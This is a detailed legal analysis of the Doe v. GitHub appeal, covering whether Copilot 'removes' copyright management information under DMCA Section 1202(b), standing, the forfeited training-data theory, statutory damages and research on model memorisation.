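The programmers argued in the *Appellants' Reply Brief* (2025) that the companies had conceded the only question on appeal. They had some grounds for this, because the companies had argued in the trial court that Section 1202(b) claims "require that copies be identical" and no longer did. But the programmers overstated the concession. They quoted OpenAI as agreeing that their arguments "rule out" a strict rule, but omitted the words "At most" from the start of its sentence. They also called the focus on removal a new theory, although Tigar had rejected a version of it in May 2023.

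The programmers made a better logical point when they argued that an identical copy without CMI suggests someone removed it, but that differences in a copy don't rule out removal. They gave the example of a thief who steals a book, tears out the copyright page and the last chapter, and sells it. The book is no longer identical to the original, but the thief clearly removed the CMI. This is a good answer to GitHub and Microsoft's claim that a lack of identicality is often "dispositive". However, a court could still treat a lack of identicality as strong evidence that no CMI was removed when there is no direct evidence of removal.

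By this stage, the two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. The programmers wrote that they had never asked for a duty to add CMI to new works, and that "Blurred Lines" was safe. They also called the degree of similarity between Copilot's output and their code a "red herring", which is surprising because their appeal was about identicality. The table applies the competing positions to Ana Example's file, assuming everyone has the state of mind the law requires.

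| What happens | Strict identicality | The companies on appeal | The programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone deletes the header and publishes the rest unchanged | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Someone deletes the header, renames a variable and publishes the result | No violation | Violation | Violation |
| Someone studies the file and writes a similar function in a new file | No violation | No violation | No violation |
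| Copilot suggests the function with a variable renamed and no header | No violation | No violation | Violation |
| Copilot suggests the function word for word with no header | Violation | No violation | Violation |

The last row suggests why the companies could give up the strict rule, which would have protected Copilot only when its output differed from the original. If liability depends on removing CMI from an existing copy, and Copilot never does this, then even an exact match is lawful.

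The parties also disputed whether the programmers had described an act of removal. The programmers argued that the companies had started with files that contained CMI and Copilot had produced the same code without it, so someone must have removed the CMI, either before training or when Copilot generated its output. As evidence, they cited Copilot's reproduction of Doe 1's comments and GitHub's filter for matching code. GitHub and Microsoft answered that a prediction without a copyright notice is not a removal.

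The programmers thought a court should resolve this after seeing evidence of how the models work. They cited *Friedman v. Live Nation*, a 2016 case about photographs, in which the Ninth Circuit allowed a plaintiff to prove removal by circumstantial evidence. It held that a "striking similarity" between two works can support an inference of copying. OpenAI objected that the photographs in that case were exact copies, down to their appearance in the plaintiff's book. Someone who reproduces a photograph from a book also has the page, with any credit on it, in front of them. The parties disputed whether Copilot handles anything like that page when it writes code, so the comparison assumes part of what the programmers had to show.

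### The friends of the court

The Authors Guild and three publishers' associations supported the programmers in an *amicus curiae* (friend-of-the-court) brief. According to a summary by the News/Media Alliance, one of those groups, the brief argued that an identicality requirement would add words to the statute and be hard to reconcile with the 1996 treaties. STM, which represents scientific and technical publishers, stressed that written works are especially vulnerable to alteration. This is a serious objection to the requirement, because someone could change a few words in an article and leave readers with nearly all of it.

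The briefs on the other side generally defended some form of the rule, for different reasons. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Knowledge* (2025) defended it as an objective way to screen out lawful uses early. The two groups feared that without it, the threat of large damages would push people to settle even claims they could defeat. They listed uses that courts had found fair but that might have violated Section 1202(b) without the rule, including Green Day's use of street art in a video and a high school choir's rearrangement of a pop song.

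Another of their examples, search engines' thumbnail pictures, fits less well, because a thumbnail is usually a smaller version of the whole image and a court might well call it an identical copy. The groups accepted that most people making fair use would eventually win on other grounds, but they were mainly concerned about the cost of litigating until then.

Authors Alliance (2025), which represents writers who want their work to reach a wide audience, asked the court to limit liability to exact copies and large, nearly exact excerpts. It worried about works like Jonathan Lethem's 2007 essay "The Ecstasy of Influence", which Lethem assembled from dozens of other authors' words without conventional attribution. The group would still hold people liable for selling an e-book without its title page or a bootleg film without its credits. But it also wanted to protect researchers who copy whole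 DVDs and strip the CMI to analyse the films by computer. An identicality requirement would not protect these researchers, because their copies are complete, so Authors Alliance also needed a separate exception for clearly lawful uses.

Two technology industry groups, Chamber of Progress and CCIA, came closest to the companies' own position. Their *Brief of Amici Curiae Chamber of Progress* (2025) presents the requirement as a safeguard to ensure that CMI was removed from an existing copy. Without it, the groups warned, Section 1202 would become a "super-copyright" that lets plaintiffs avoid registration, fair use and the usual limits on damages. A group of intellectual property law professors also backed the companies, but the programmers' reply cited the professors' brief as accepting that superficial changes do not defeat liability. If the programmers read the brief correctly, even some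 of the companies' allies rejected the strict rule.

The judges heard the case in San Francisco on February 11, 2026, according to *Doe 1 v. Github*, a page on ChatGPT Is Eating the World that tracks the appeal. By then, no party was asking for a strict identicality requirement.

### Bersh's case for keeping the rule in AI lawsuits

In March 2026, a month after the hearing, Bersh argued for such a rule in lawsuits over large language models. Under her proposal, developers would be liable only for outputs that exactly match their training data. She chose this standard because an exact match makes it clear that CMI is missing, and because she thinks developers have the technical means to prevent such matches.

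She starts from the premise that Section 1202 doesn't suit language models. In her view, training necessarily separates CMI from its source, so ordinary training breaks the law if the section is read literally. Developers can't easily fix this by adding credits later, because tracing an output to particular training examples is still difficult, and a list of hundreds of thousands of contributing works would help nobody. If near matches also counted, she argues, developers could owe billions of dollars for well-intentioned and unavoidable uses, and the courts might never decide whether training is fair use.

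Bersh compares her proposal to Congress's allowance for broadcasters when preserving CMI would be technically infeasible or cause financial hardship. The comparison also suggests the best reply to her, which is that Congress wrote that allowance into the statute and wrote nothing similar for language models. A court that adopted her rule would be making an exception for one industry, based on a word that Congress used in the adjacent section but left out of this one.

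Her rule would also be easy to get around, and it would give developers a reason to tune a model to make small cosmetic changes, as the programmers accused GitHub of doing. The companies' focus on removal avoids this problem because changing a variable's name wouldn't affect whether there was a violation.

Finally, requiring identical copies does not by itself protect developers from liability for training. A developer who copies a file, deletes its header and trains a model on the rest has removed CMI from an identical copy. The programmers argued in their opening brief that they should win for this reason even under Tigar's rule. Bersh can avoid this result only by limiting liability to outputs, and that limit needs its own justification.

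## Why could the programmers sue, and why was their claim about training data not heard?

The Ninth Circuit had to decide whether the programmers had standing before it could decide what "remove" means. Tigar had sent it only the question about identicality, but a federal appeals court must satisfy itself that plaintiffs are entitled to sue, even if nobody raises the point. Both sets of defendants challenged standing and lost. The programmers argued on appeal that the companies had also broken the law when they prepared the training data, but the panel refused to consider this because the programmers had not raised it properly in the trial court.

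### What the programmers had to show

To have standing, plaintiffs must have suffered a concrete injury of their own or face an imminent one. The defendant must be responsible for the injury, and a court must be able to do something about it. Plaintiffs must show all of this separately for each claim and each remedy they want.

The programmers' original complaint put the damages under the DMCA at more than $9 billion. By the time of the appeal, their second amended complaint had dropped that demand and, under the DMCA, asked only for an injunction requiring Copilot to include CMI with its output. OpenAI pointed out that the programmers had still told the Ninth Circuit, when asking for permission to appeal, that damages "could reach billions of dollars".

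An injunction protects people from future harm, so the programmers had to show that Copilot was likely to reproduce their code again, not just that it had done so in the past. The Supreme Court accepts a future injury if there is a "substantial risk" that it will happen. The companies preferred the wording of a 1990 Ninth Circuit case, *Nelsen v. King County*, which requires "a very significant possibility". That case concerned conditions at an alcohol treatment centre. To suffer the same harm again, a former patient would have had to stay poor, start drinking again, commit an alcohol-related offence and end up back in the same centre, with its conditions no better. The court found this too speculative.

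### Would Copilot give the code to anyone else?

GitHub and Microsoft argued that the programmers had not shown that Copilot had ever given their code to an ordinary user, or ever would. The programmers' files were among billions of lines of training code, and the complaint gave no reason to think Copilot would reproduce those files in particular. GitHub's figure of about 1% covered matches with anyone's code.

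OpenAI added that the programmers' own complaint cited research finding that a model is more likely to reproduce an example that appears many times in its training data. The programmers never said that their code appeared many times in the data, and in Doe 2's case they had said that the arrangement of the code appeared in only one place on GitHub.

The companies also dismissed the programmers' tests as staged. To get the Doe 1 example, the programmers typed 22 lines of Doe 1's code verbatim before Copilot suggested 18 more. OpenAI argued that anyone who could do that would presumably already have the whole file, including the copyright notice. The companies relied on *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), in which the Supreme Court held that people could not create standing by spending money to protect themselves from surveillance they merely feared.

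The programmers replied in the *Appellants' Reply Brief* that the tests had revealed an existing injury rather than caused one, much as a credit check after a data breach can reveal that someone has misused the victim's details. They cited *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), in which the Supreme Court let a tester who had posed as a renter sue over housing discrimination. OpenAI argued that the programmers, unlike such testers, had not shown that the same thing was likely to happen without their efforts.

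The programmers also said that their prompts were not so strange, because people use Copilot to complete functions they have started writing. This is reasonable for the tests that began with a function's name and a few lines, but less convincing for 22 lines copied from a particular file.

The programmers also argued from scale. They wrote that Copilot was processing over 400 million queries a day by 2025, so a match rate of 1% would mean more than 1.4 billion matches a year. The multiplication is correct, but it applies a rate published before the lawsuit to much later usage. The total also includes matches with other people's code. If most of the matches are common boilerplate, a rare file might never be among them. The tests are better evidence against this objection than the statistics, because they suggest that Copilot can reproduce unusual code when given the right prompt.

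The panel held that the programmers had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. In his account of the complaint, Miller quotes the allegation that the possibility of identical copies "is only increasing as the model scales", and he notes the examples of nearly verbatim output. The panel had to take these allegations as true, so its ruling doesn't establish that Copilot has ever given the programmers' code to a stranger. If the claim had survived, the companies could have challenged the risk later with evidence of how people use the tool.

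The panel could find a risk of injury and still hold that Copilot's conduct was lawful, because these are separate questions. When judges consider standing, they assume that the plaintiffs' legal theory is correct and ask whether the plaintiffs would then have suffered a wrong. They test the theory afterwards. The companies probably gained more from losing on standing than they would have from winning, because a win would have ended the appeal without a ruling on what Section 1202(b) means. Other AI developers would then have had no precedent to cite.

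### Why two news publishers could not sue

A New York federal court had reached a different result in *Raw Story v. OpenAI* (2024). Two news publishers, Raw Story and AlterNet, claimed that OpenAI had removed CMI from their articles before using them to train ChatGPT. Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the claim for lack of standing. She held that the removal alone had done the publishers no concrete harm, and she considered the possibility that ChatGPT would reproduce their articles "remote".

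OpenAI told the Ninth Circuit that the programmers' claim should fail for the same reason. The programmers answered that the publishers had given no examples of ChatGPT reproducing their work and had said nothing about how often it might. They also argued that OpenAI had trained Codex on a targeted collection of code, whereas the model in *Raw Story* was trained on a "scrape of most of the internet". The second distinction is fairly weak, since billions of lines of code is also a very large collection. The first is much stronger. After Tigar's 2023 ruling, the law firm Skadden (2023) concluded that plaintiffs need a direct connection between their own work in the training data and the model's output, and three of the programmers had one by the time of the appeal.

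In *The Intercept v. OpenAI* (2025), Jed Rakoff, another judge on the New York court, disagreed with McMahon's approach. As the programmers' reply explains, he compared the removal of CMI to an injury to property, which can harm the owner even if nobody publishes the result. OpenAI had objected there too that no ordinary user would type the plaintiff's prompts. Rakoff thought this objection confused standing with the merits.

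| Case | Main complaint | Examples of the plaintiff's work in the output? | Standing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Raw Story v. OpenAI* (2024) | OpenAI removed CMI from articles before training | No | No |
| *The Intercept v. OpenAI* (2025) | OpenAI removed CMI from articles before training | Yes, from the publisher's own prompts | Yes |
| *Doe v. GitHub* (2026) | Copilot produces code without its CMI | Yes, from the programmers' own prompts | Yes |

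The Ninth Circuit's ruling is compatible with *Raw Story*, because the programmers had the kind of examples that the publishers lacked. The court based standing on the risk of future output, so it did not need to choose between McMahon and Rakoff on whether removing CMI is itself an injury. That issue went to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, in the *Raw Story* appeal. *ChatGPT Is Eating the World* reported that the Second Circuit had scheduled the argument for March 18, 2026, five weeks after the Copilot hearing.

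### The argument about training data

The programmers' claim about Copilot's suggestions is the output theory. On this theory, OpenAI could have trained its model on Ana Example's complete file, header included, and the violation would come later, when Copilot suggested her function without its header to someone else. On the input theory, someone at OpenAI would have copied her file, deleted the header and trained the model on the rest. If that violates (b)(1), the violation is complete before anyone uses Copilot.

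The input theory could have helped the programmers a great deal because it avoids the companies' main defence, that Copilot never removes anything from an existing copy. The programmers would still have had to prove the required state of mind. They raised the theory in their opening brief on appeal.

OpenAI replied that the programmers also lacked standing to make this argument, because the remedy they had asked for, an order to add CMI to Copilot's future output, could not undo a deletion already made during training. The programmers answered that training was continuing and that each new suggestion without CMI made the original harm worse. The companies' main objection was that the programmers had never made the argument about training to Tigar.

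### What the lawyer told Tigar

Much of this dispute was about a 2023 hearing on the first motions to dismiss. Tigar doubted that training on open-source code could breach an attribution condition, and the programmers' lawyer answered, "Perhaps it doesn't." Both companies quote this in their briefs as a concession, but it was a concession about licences. A developer could in principle comply with a licence during training and still violate Section 1202 by deleting a notice.

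The lawyer's description of the technology did more damage. According to OpenAI, the lawyer told Tigar that the models had ingested the code "including the licenses", and that Copilot took in the licences but "knows not to spit that out". The lawyer was in effect describing the output theory and contradicting the input theory, because licences that went into the model had not been removed beforehand.

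It was Judge Tigar, not the programmers' lawyer, who said that the case "is not about training." OpenAI's brief attributes the remark to him and cites the record of the same hearing. A judge's remark is not an admission by the plaintiffs, but the programmers did learn from it how Tigar understood their case, and GitHub and Microsoft wrote that the programmers did not contest it. Tigar made a similar point in a footnote to his May 2023 ruling, which said the programmers had not alleged any injury from the use of their code as training data. They amended their complaint twice after that ruling.

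GitHub and Microsoft then said that the programmers had left the input theory out of their responses to three rounds of motions to dismiss, their request for reconsideration, their request for an early appeal and their petition to the Ninth Circuit. OpenAI added that the programmers had not said in their complaint who had removed CMI before training, or how or when. It also noted that the question the Ninth Circuit had agreed to hear, about identical copies, mattered only to the output theory.

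The programmers argued in the *Appellants' Reply Brief* that their complaint had already included the theory. They had alleged that early versions of Copilot sometimes produced licence text and that later versions did not. One explanation, they argued, was that the companies had begun to strip CMI from the training data so that the model could not memorise it. The programmers said they could not be more specific because only the companies knew how the data had been prepared. OpenAI argued from the same allegation that the training data must have contained licences, since early versions produced them. Both could be right, because later versions may have been trained on different data, but the programmers had not alleged this in their complaint.

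Their best evidence was an exchange in the trial court. The programmers had objected to the removal of CMI from digital copies "before distribution", and GitHub had responded that the programmers "now focus on the pre-distribution removal of CMI", so it had noticed some change of emphasis. But "before distribution" could also describe removal while Copilot is producing a suggestion, a moment before the user sees it. A judge who had already said that the case was not about training could easily miss that the programmers meant training data.

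The panel held that the programmers had forfeited the input theory. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reported that this was because they had not given sufficient notice that they wished to pursue it. GitHub and Microsoft had called it a waiver, which means deliberately giving up an argument. A party can forfeit an argument simply by failing to raise it properly, so the programmers could lose theirs even if their lawyer never meant to abandon it at the hearing.

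The programmers had complained that the companies were also changing their arguments, by giving up the strict identicality rule. On appeal, the side that won in the trial court can usually defend its victory on other grounds that the record supports, but the losing side generally cannot overturn the decision with an argument that the trial judge had no fair chance to consider.

Because of the forfeiture, the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether a developer may strip CMI from training data. The panel ruled on what Copilot does when it generates code, so a developer who deletes copyright notices before training cannot cite the decision as permission. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), from one of the industry groups that supported the companies, overstates the ruling in its headline, which says that the court "saves AI Training". Another plaintiff can still raise the input theory, and would be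 wise to include it in the first complaint and ask for a remedy that addresses the training itself.

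## Why did the court hold that Copilot does not remove copyright information?

With standing established and the input theory forfeited, the panel only had to decide whether Copilot "removes or alters" CMI when it suggests code. Miller held that it does not, joined by Judge Sidney Thomas and Stanley Blumenfeld, a trial judge who sat with them for the case. A person can only remove CMI from something that has it, and by the programmers' own account, Copilot writes code that never had any.

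### Removing information and leaving it out

Miller introduces the statute with a line from an earlier Ninth Circuit case, in which the court wrote that Congress meant the DMCA to ease "the problems presented by copyright enforcement in the digital age". That purpose is too broad to favor either side or settle what counts as removal, so the result depended on the words "remove or alter".

In ordinary English, someone who deletes the header from a copy of Ana Example's `csv_tidy.py` has removed her copyright notice, and someone who changes "Ana Example" to "Acme Ltd" has altered it. Someone who writes a similar function in a new file without a header has done neither, because that file never had a notice. *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), a trade-press article whose headline names the wrong court, quotes Miller making this point.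 According to Miller, a person who "creates a new work and fails to include CMI" cannot "be said to have 'removed' or 'altered' anything".

The programmers also relied on the ordinary meaning of "remove," so the two sides roughly agreed on its definition but disagreed about whether Copilot had anything to remove.

The panel's rule also requires that the CMI come from "a copy of an existing protected work". GitHub and Microsoft had likewise argued that CMI belongs to particular copies of a work. A judge therefore has to find a file that had the header and someone who removed it. Copilot's suggestion can't be that file, since it never had a header. The programmers' files on GitHub don't qualify either, because nobody claims that Copilot changed them. That leaves the copies that the companies made for training, but those are part of the input theory, which the panel declined to consider.

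The same reasoning probably covers a header that Copilot writes with the wrong name, because the tool would have made up a notice rather than altering an existing one. Such a header might count as false CMI under Section 1202(a), but Tigar had dismissed that claim in 2023.

### What the complaint said about Copilot

The panel rejected the programmers' claim based on how their own complaint described the technology. Miller repeats their description of Copilot as a tool that predicts likely code, then holds that their "allegations show" that Copilot creates new works.

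A tool that retrieved stored code would work differently:

1. The operator keeps a copy of `csv_tidy.py` in a database, header included.
2. A user types `def drop_blank_rows`, and the tool searches the database for files that contain those words.
3. The tool finds Ana Example's file and sends the user the function without the lines above it.

Here an existing copy has the header and loses it at the third step. Ana Example's lawyer could identify that step in a complaint. The programmers' description of Copilot includes no such step, because the model never has her file open while it predicts code.

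The holding therefore covers only Copilot as the programmers described it, and another plaintiff could describe a different product. If a model often generated a licence header along with the code, and a second program deleted the header before the user saw the result, the generated text would have contained CMI. The companies might answer that this text was an internal draft and not a copy of an existing work, and it isn't obvious who would win. The programmers alleged that the companies changed Copilot so that it stopped producing licence text, but Miller's summary of the complaint mentions no such second program.

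### Why the distribution claim failed too

The programmers also sued under (b)(3), which covers distributing works. A distributor can violate it without having removed the copyright information themselves. For example, a website operator can violate (b)(3) by posting a photograph they know someone else cropped to hide the photographer's name, if they also have the required knowledge about infringement.

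The distribution claim still requires a removal that the distributor knew about. The programmers pointed to two possible removers, Copilot when it generates code and whoever prepared the training data. The panel rejected the first and declined to consider the second, so the distribution claim failed along with the removal claim.

By forfeiting the input theory, the programmers may therefore also have lost the argument that the companies stripped the notices before training and then knowingly distributed copies of the stripped code through Copilot. They would have had to show that a suggestion generated months later is a copy of the file that lost its header, which would not have been simple. But the point that Copilot's output "never contained" CMI would have been a much weaker answer to that argument.

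As CCIA quotes it, the opinion says plaintiffs must allege that "defendants removed or altered CMI", which could cause problems in later distribution cases. Read literally, this would protect the website in the example above, because someone else cropped the photograph. That reading is hard to defend, since (b)(3) doesn't require the defendant to be the one who removed the CMI. The panel had no reason to consider removal by third parties, and later judges probably won't apply the wording literally.

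### What happened to the identicality requirement

Tigar had asked the Ninth Circuit whether Section 1202(b) contains an identicality requirement, and the panel affirmed his order because the programmers had not alleged removal. The panel could rule on that ground because the Supreme Court held in *Yamaha v. Calhoun* (1996) that an appeals court hearing this kind of early appeal reviews the trial judge's order and isn't confined to the question the judge wrote.

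The strict identicality requirement appears to be gone in the Ninth Circuit, replaced by a requirement of actual removal. In the passage that CCIA quotes, Miller writes that "merely alleging that a similar or derivative work does not include the CMI" is not enough "without facts showing its removal or alteration". This implies that a plaintiff who has such facts can sue over a work that is only similar to the original or derived from it. Under a strict identicality requirement, that plaintiff would lose even with those facts.

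According to CCIA, the court still recognised that similarities between two works can be circumstantial evidence that someone removed CMI. If a company published a file matching Ana Example's line for line, including a misspelled comment, but without her header, a judge could infer that someone at the company had her file and deleted the header, even without a witness. The same match in Copilot's output is much weaker evidence of removal, because the programmers themselves had supplied another explanation for it.

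The change helps some plaintiffs. Under the strict rule, someone who deleted a header could escape liability by renaming one variable, but renaming the variable is no longer enough by itself. The publishers in STM's coalition wanted this change for articles and books, although the side they supported lost the appeal.

The new test is worse for the Copilot programmers than the old one. Tigar had faulted them for having no example of an identical copy, which suggested that finding one might save the claim. Under Miller's test, even many identical copies would not be enough without facts about removal.

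Two of the groups that had filed briefs supporting the companies welcomed the decision within days. Mullin, writing for EFF on the day of the ruling, called it a big win for internet users and programmers and said the court had agreed with EFF's brief. The court did agree with EFF on the result and that the DMCA creates no general right to attribution. But EFF and Public Knowledge (2025) had also defended identicality as an objective test that would let courts dismiss weak claims early. Removal is a question about conduct, so a judge may find it harder to decide from a complaint alone than whether two works match. The new test does suit their example of a school choir, since someone who writes a fresh arrangement of a song removes nothing from the original sheet music. Mullin also describes the programmers' complaint as one about "similar" code, which understates the ruling because they had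 alleged identical copies as well.

CCIA, which had filed a joint brief with Chamber of Progress, said the court had adopted their position. John Lee, its head of intellectual property policy, added that the decision is no "blanket defense" for AI-generated code, which can still lead to liability under copyright law or the DMCA. He also presented the case as partly about whether training on public code is lawful, and recalled that the joint brief called such training fair use, but the panel had no infringement claim before it and did not rule on that question.

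Miller's rule also does little to address a concern CCIA (2025) raised when it announced the joint brief, that people who make memes or edit images may remove CMI and face legal risk. Someone who crops a photographer's name out of a picture to make a meme has removed CMI from an existing copy. They can no longer argue in defense that the meme isn't identical to the photograph, and would have to rely on fair use or the intent requirement. Tigar's rule may have offered more protection to people who edit others' material by hand.

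### Why the difference between the two laws matters

Vaughan-Nichols also quotes the court as declining to turn "run-of-the-mill copyright-infringement claims" into DMCA claims. OpenAI had warned in its brief that if a missing notice were enough for a DMCA claim, many people who could sue for infringement would prefer to sue under Section 1202 because of the damages.

For infringement, a court can award damages without proof of loss, normally from $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The award covers all the infringements of that work in the lawsuit, however many copies the defendant made. The owner generally must also have registered the work before the infringement began. Under Section 1202, the range is $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation, so the total grows with the number of violations. The owner doesn't need to have registered the work to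 receive this award.

The programmers' $9 billion figure shows how fast it can grow. They reached it by the method they later used in the amended complaint, but assumed that all 1.2 million Copilot users, not just 1% of them, had received licensed code once. At the lowest award:

1,200,000 users × 1 suggestion × 3 violations × $2,500 = $9 billion

The same assumptions give $90 billion at the highest award. *Computer Coders Appeal $9 Billion Copyright Lawsuit Against OpenAI and Microsoft* (2026), a news report on the February hearing, still used the $9 billion figure, although the programmers had already dropped that demand.

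The next table compares the two laws, counting three violations for each suggestion, as the programmers do. The comparison assumes that the owners registered every work in time, that the infringement wasn't wilful and that the plaintiffs win.

| What Copilot does | Infringement damages | Section 1202 damages |
|---|---|---|
| Gives one user one author's code | $750 to $30,000 | $7,500 to $75,000 |
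| Gives 1,000 users the same author's code | $750 to $30,000 | $7.5 million to $75 million |
| Gives 1.2 million users code from a different work each | $900 million to $36 billion | $9 billion to $90 billion |

The important difference is in the second row, where infringement damages stay the same when more people receive the code but Section 1202 damages rise a thousandfold. Even in the last row, the companies' worst case under infringement law, the minimum for infringement is a tenth of the DMCA figure.

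A court might well have rejected the programmers' arithmetic. It could have counted a single missing header as one violation, which would cut the $9 billion to $3 billion. Judges have also counted violations conservatively. In *McClatchey v. Associated Press* (2007), a Pennsylvania federal court treated a news agency's distribution of one photograph to 1,147 subscribers as a single violation. That decision would give Copilot's makers only limited help, because the agency sent the photograph out once, while Copilot writes a separate suggestion for each user.

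The programmers could answer that Congress had already dealt with the danger by requiring proof of intent. A songwriter who borrows a groove is unlikely to leave out the earlier songwriter's name knowing that this will help someone infringe. The songwriter would therefore probably win at trial, but may still have to pay for the litigation leading up to it, since Tigar had let the claim against GitHub past the first round of motions on fairly general allegations about what the company knew. A removal requirement lets a judge stop some of these cases earlier.

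The concern explains why a court wouldn't want Section 1202 to cover works that are merely similar, but not why the law should ignore exact copies, which are far fewer. The panel could have addressed most of the concern by limiting liability to exact matches, as Bersh had proposed. The panel had to rely on the meaning of "remove" to exclude exact copies as well.

### Four cases

Courts distinguish a holding, which decides the case before them and binds lower courts, from the inferences people draw from it. The panel considered only the Copilot case among the four below. The table assumes that nobody had the author's permission and that the defendant had the state of mind the law requires.

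| Case | Did anyone remove CMI? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A person deletes the header from Ana Example's file and republishes the file | Yes | Inference, but a very safe one |
| A search tool returns her stored file without its header | Probably | Inference |
| Copilot generates her function word for word, with no header | No | Holding, if Copilot works as the complaint describes |
| A coding agent opens her file in a repository and copies it without the header | Probably | Inference, and the least certain |

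The first case is what the statute plainly covers. An existing copy had the header and a person took it off.

The search tool is a harder case than it looks, because the file in the database keeps its header and only the version that reaches the user lacks one. *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (1999), a California trial court decision, favours the operator. In that case, an image search engine showed small versions of a photographer's pictures without the copyright notices from his web pages. The judge held that (b)(1) covers only the removal of CMI from the plaintiff's own product or original work, and added that nothing showed the loss was more than a side effect of how the software collected pictures. But those notices were on the pages around the pictures, while Ana Example's notice is inside the file. An operator who had programmed the tool to skip the first five lines of every file would also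 struggle to call the loss a side effect.

*Stevens* left a similar problem open, since CoreLogic's smaller picture files had never held the originals' metadata.

A coding agent can produce the same headerless file in several ways. In `csv_tidy.py`, the header and the blank line after it take up the first five lines, and the function starts on the sixth. An agent might run either of these sets of commands:

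```
# Copy the whole file, then delete lines 1 to 5
cp csv_tidy.py rows.py
sed -i '1,5d' rows.py

# Copy only from line 6 onwards
tail -n +6 csv_tidy.py > rows.py
```

Both sets of commands produce an identical `rows.py`. The first set briefly puts Ana Example's notice in the new file and then deletes it, which is removal on any reading. The second never puts the notice in the new file, so Miller's words about works that "never contained that information" might cover it if taken literally. But it would be strange if liability depended on which commands the agent chose, and a court would probably say that someone who copies a file's code but not its notice has removed the notice. If so, removal depends on whether the process started with a copy that contained CMI.

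The agent could also read the whole file into its prompt and have the model write the function out again, one token at a time. The complaint attributed the same kind of prediction to Copilot, so an agent's developer would cite the ruling. But this agent has Ana Example's file, including the notice, in its prompt. The programmers never alleged that this was true of Copilot's ordinary suggestions, so the panel did not decide such a case. The plaintiff would also have to show what the user or the developer knew, because Section 1202 requires a particular state of mind in a person or company, and a program's choice of command doesn't prove it.

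### Isn't a word-for-word copy still a copy?

Suppose Copilot gives a stranger a function exactly as Ana Example wrote it, but without her name. To Ana, it makes no difference whether software cut the header off her file or wrote the function out anew.

The Copyright Act partly supports her. It defines copies as objects in which a work is fixed "by any method now known or later ...", so text from a language model can be a copy just as a photocopy can. The panel's phrase "new works" also describes an exact match poorly, because a new work in copyright law needs some originality of its own and a word-for-word reproduction has none. Bersh goes further and reads Section 1202 as requiring anyone who copies a work to copy its CMI too, so that every user will know the terms. On that reading, Copilot violates the section each time it reproduces a function without the notice, however it arrived at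 the text.

The best reply accepts that the output is a copy. That matters for infringement, but (b)(1) is about what someone did to the CMI. A student who writes out a memorized poem without the poet's name has made a copy, and selling it might well infringe the copyright. Yet most people would say that the student left the name off, not that the student removed it. Congress could have required everyone who copies a work to include its CMI, which is how Bersh describes the law, but it chose the words "remove or alter".

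On this view, the panel didn't need to call Copilot's suggestions new works. It could have called them new copies, since nobody made them by removing copyright information from an old copy. Calling them new works also doesn't make them lawful in other respects. Karen Sandler, a lawyer who runs the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports open-source projects, told Vaughan-Nichols that the court noted in its decision that generating code may be infringement. She warned that the decision is "very easy to overread".

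The reply seems right about the statute's text, but it leaves part of the statute's purpose unmet. Someone who receives GPL code from Copilot without the notice knows no more about the share-alike duty than someone who receives a file with the notice removed. A developer whose tool looks up stored files may also now face more risk under Section 1202 than one whose model reproduces the same code from its weights, even though the first developer could more easily show users the author's name.

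The reply also depends on the comparison with the student's memory. If evidence showed that a model's weights hold whole files, including their notices, in a form that software can recover, the model's output would look more like the search tool's. A plaintiff could then argue that a copy with CMI had existed all along.

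## Does Copilot really write new code, or does it reproduce stored code?

The Ninth Circuit made no technical finding about Copilot. Miller took his description of the tool from the complaint, in which the programmers allege both that Copilot predicts likely code and that it sometimes produces "identical copies of code Copilot was trained on". Research on language models suggests that both can be true, because a model can reproduce a passage of its training data by predicting it one token at a time.

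### How a model stores a passage without keeping the file

The Yale researcher A. Feder Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a piece of training text if its weights contain that text in some form. Extraction happens when the model reproduces the text in its output. Some memorised passages can't be extracted, so failing to extract a passage doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorised it.

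The programmers cited *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) in support of their DMCA claim. In that paper, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues gave language models the opening of a passage from the training data and checked whether the models continued it exactly. The models did so more often when the passage appeared many times in the data, when the prompt included more of the passage, and when the model was larger.

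All three effects make sense given how training works. If a passage appears in a thousand files, the training software adjusts the weights towards the same sequence a thousand times. If it appears only once, later files can undo most of the effect. A long prompt helps because it narrows the possible continuations. Many Python files contain `return [`, but very few have the same twenty lines before it. A larger model has more weights, so it can store the details of particular passages as well as the general patterns of the language.

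A small calculation shows how these effects add up. Suppose a user types `def drop_blank_rows(rows):` and the model has to produce the rest of Ana Example's function, `return [r for r in rows if any(r)]`. Counting each word and symbol as one token, that takes 13 tokens. The chance of the whole run is the chance of the first token, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on:

P(run) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₃

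Most of these tokens are easy to predict from the code before them. For example, `in` almost certainly follows `[r for r`. Only four involve much choice: `return` (another programmer might start with a loop), the opening bracket, the first `r` (many people would write `row`) and `any`. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Token | Model trained without her file | Model trained on many copies of her file |
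|---|---|---|
| `return` | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| `[` | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| First `r` | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| `any` | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| Each of the other nine | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| **The whole line** | **0.02** | **0.74** |
| **Ten lines like this in a row** | **About 1 in 100 million billion** | **0.05** |

The first model writes Ana's line word for word one time in fifty, although nobody trained it on her file. Code is predictable, so a one-line match is weak evidence that a model was trained on the file. The first model would essentially never write ten matching lines, while the second does so about once in twenty attempts. If the software always picks the most likely token, the second model writes all ten lines every time, because Ana's token is the most likely one at each step.

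Researchers therefore look for long matches. According to Cooper, the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words of English. Ana's function is shorter than that, so by this standard even a perfect copy of it would not show that a model had memorised her file.

### How often Copilot recited code in ordinary use

GitHub (2021) measured how often this happened during an internal trial in which nearly 300 employees used an early version of Copilot in their daily work. The study covered only Python, with 453,780 suggestions from 396 "user weeks" (weeks in which one person used Copilot for Python).

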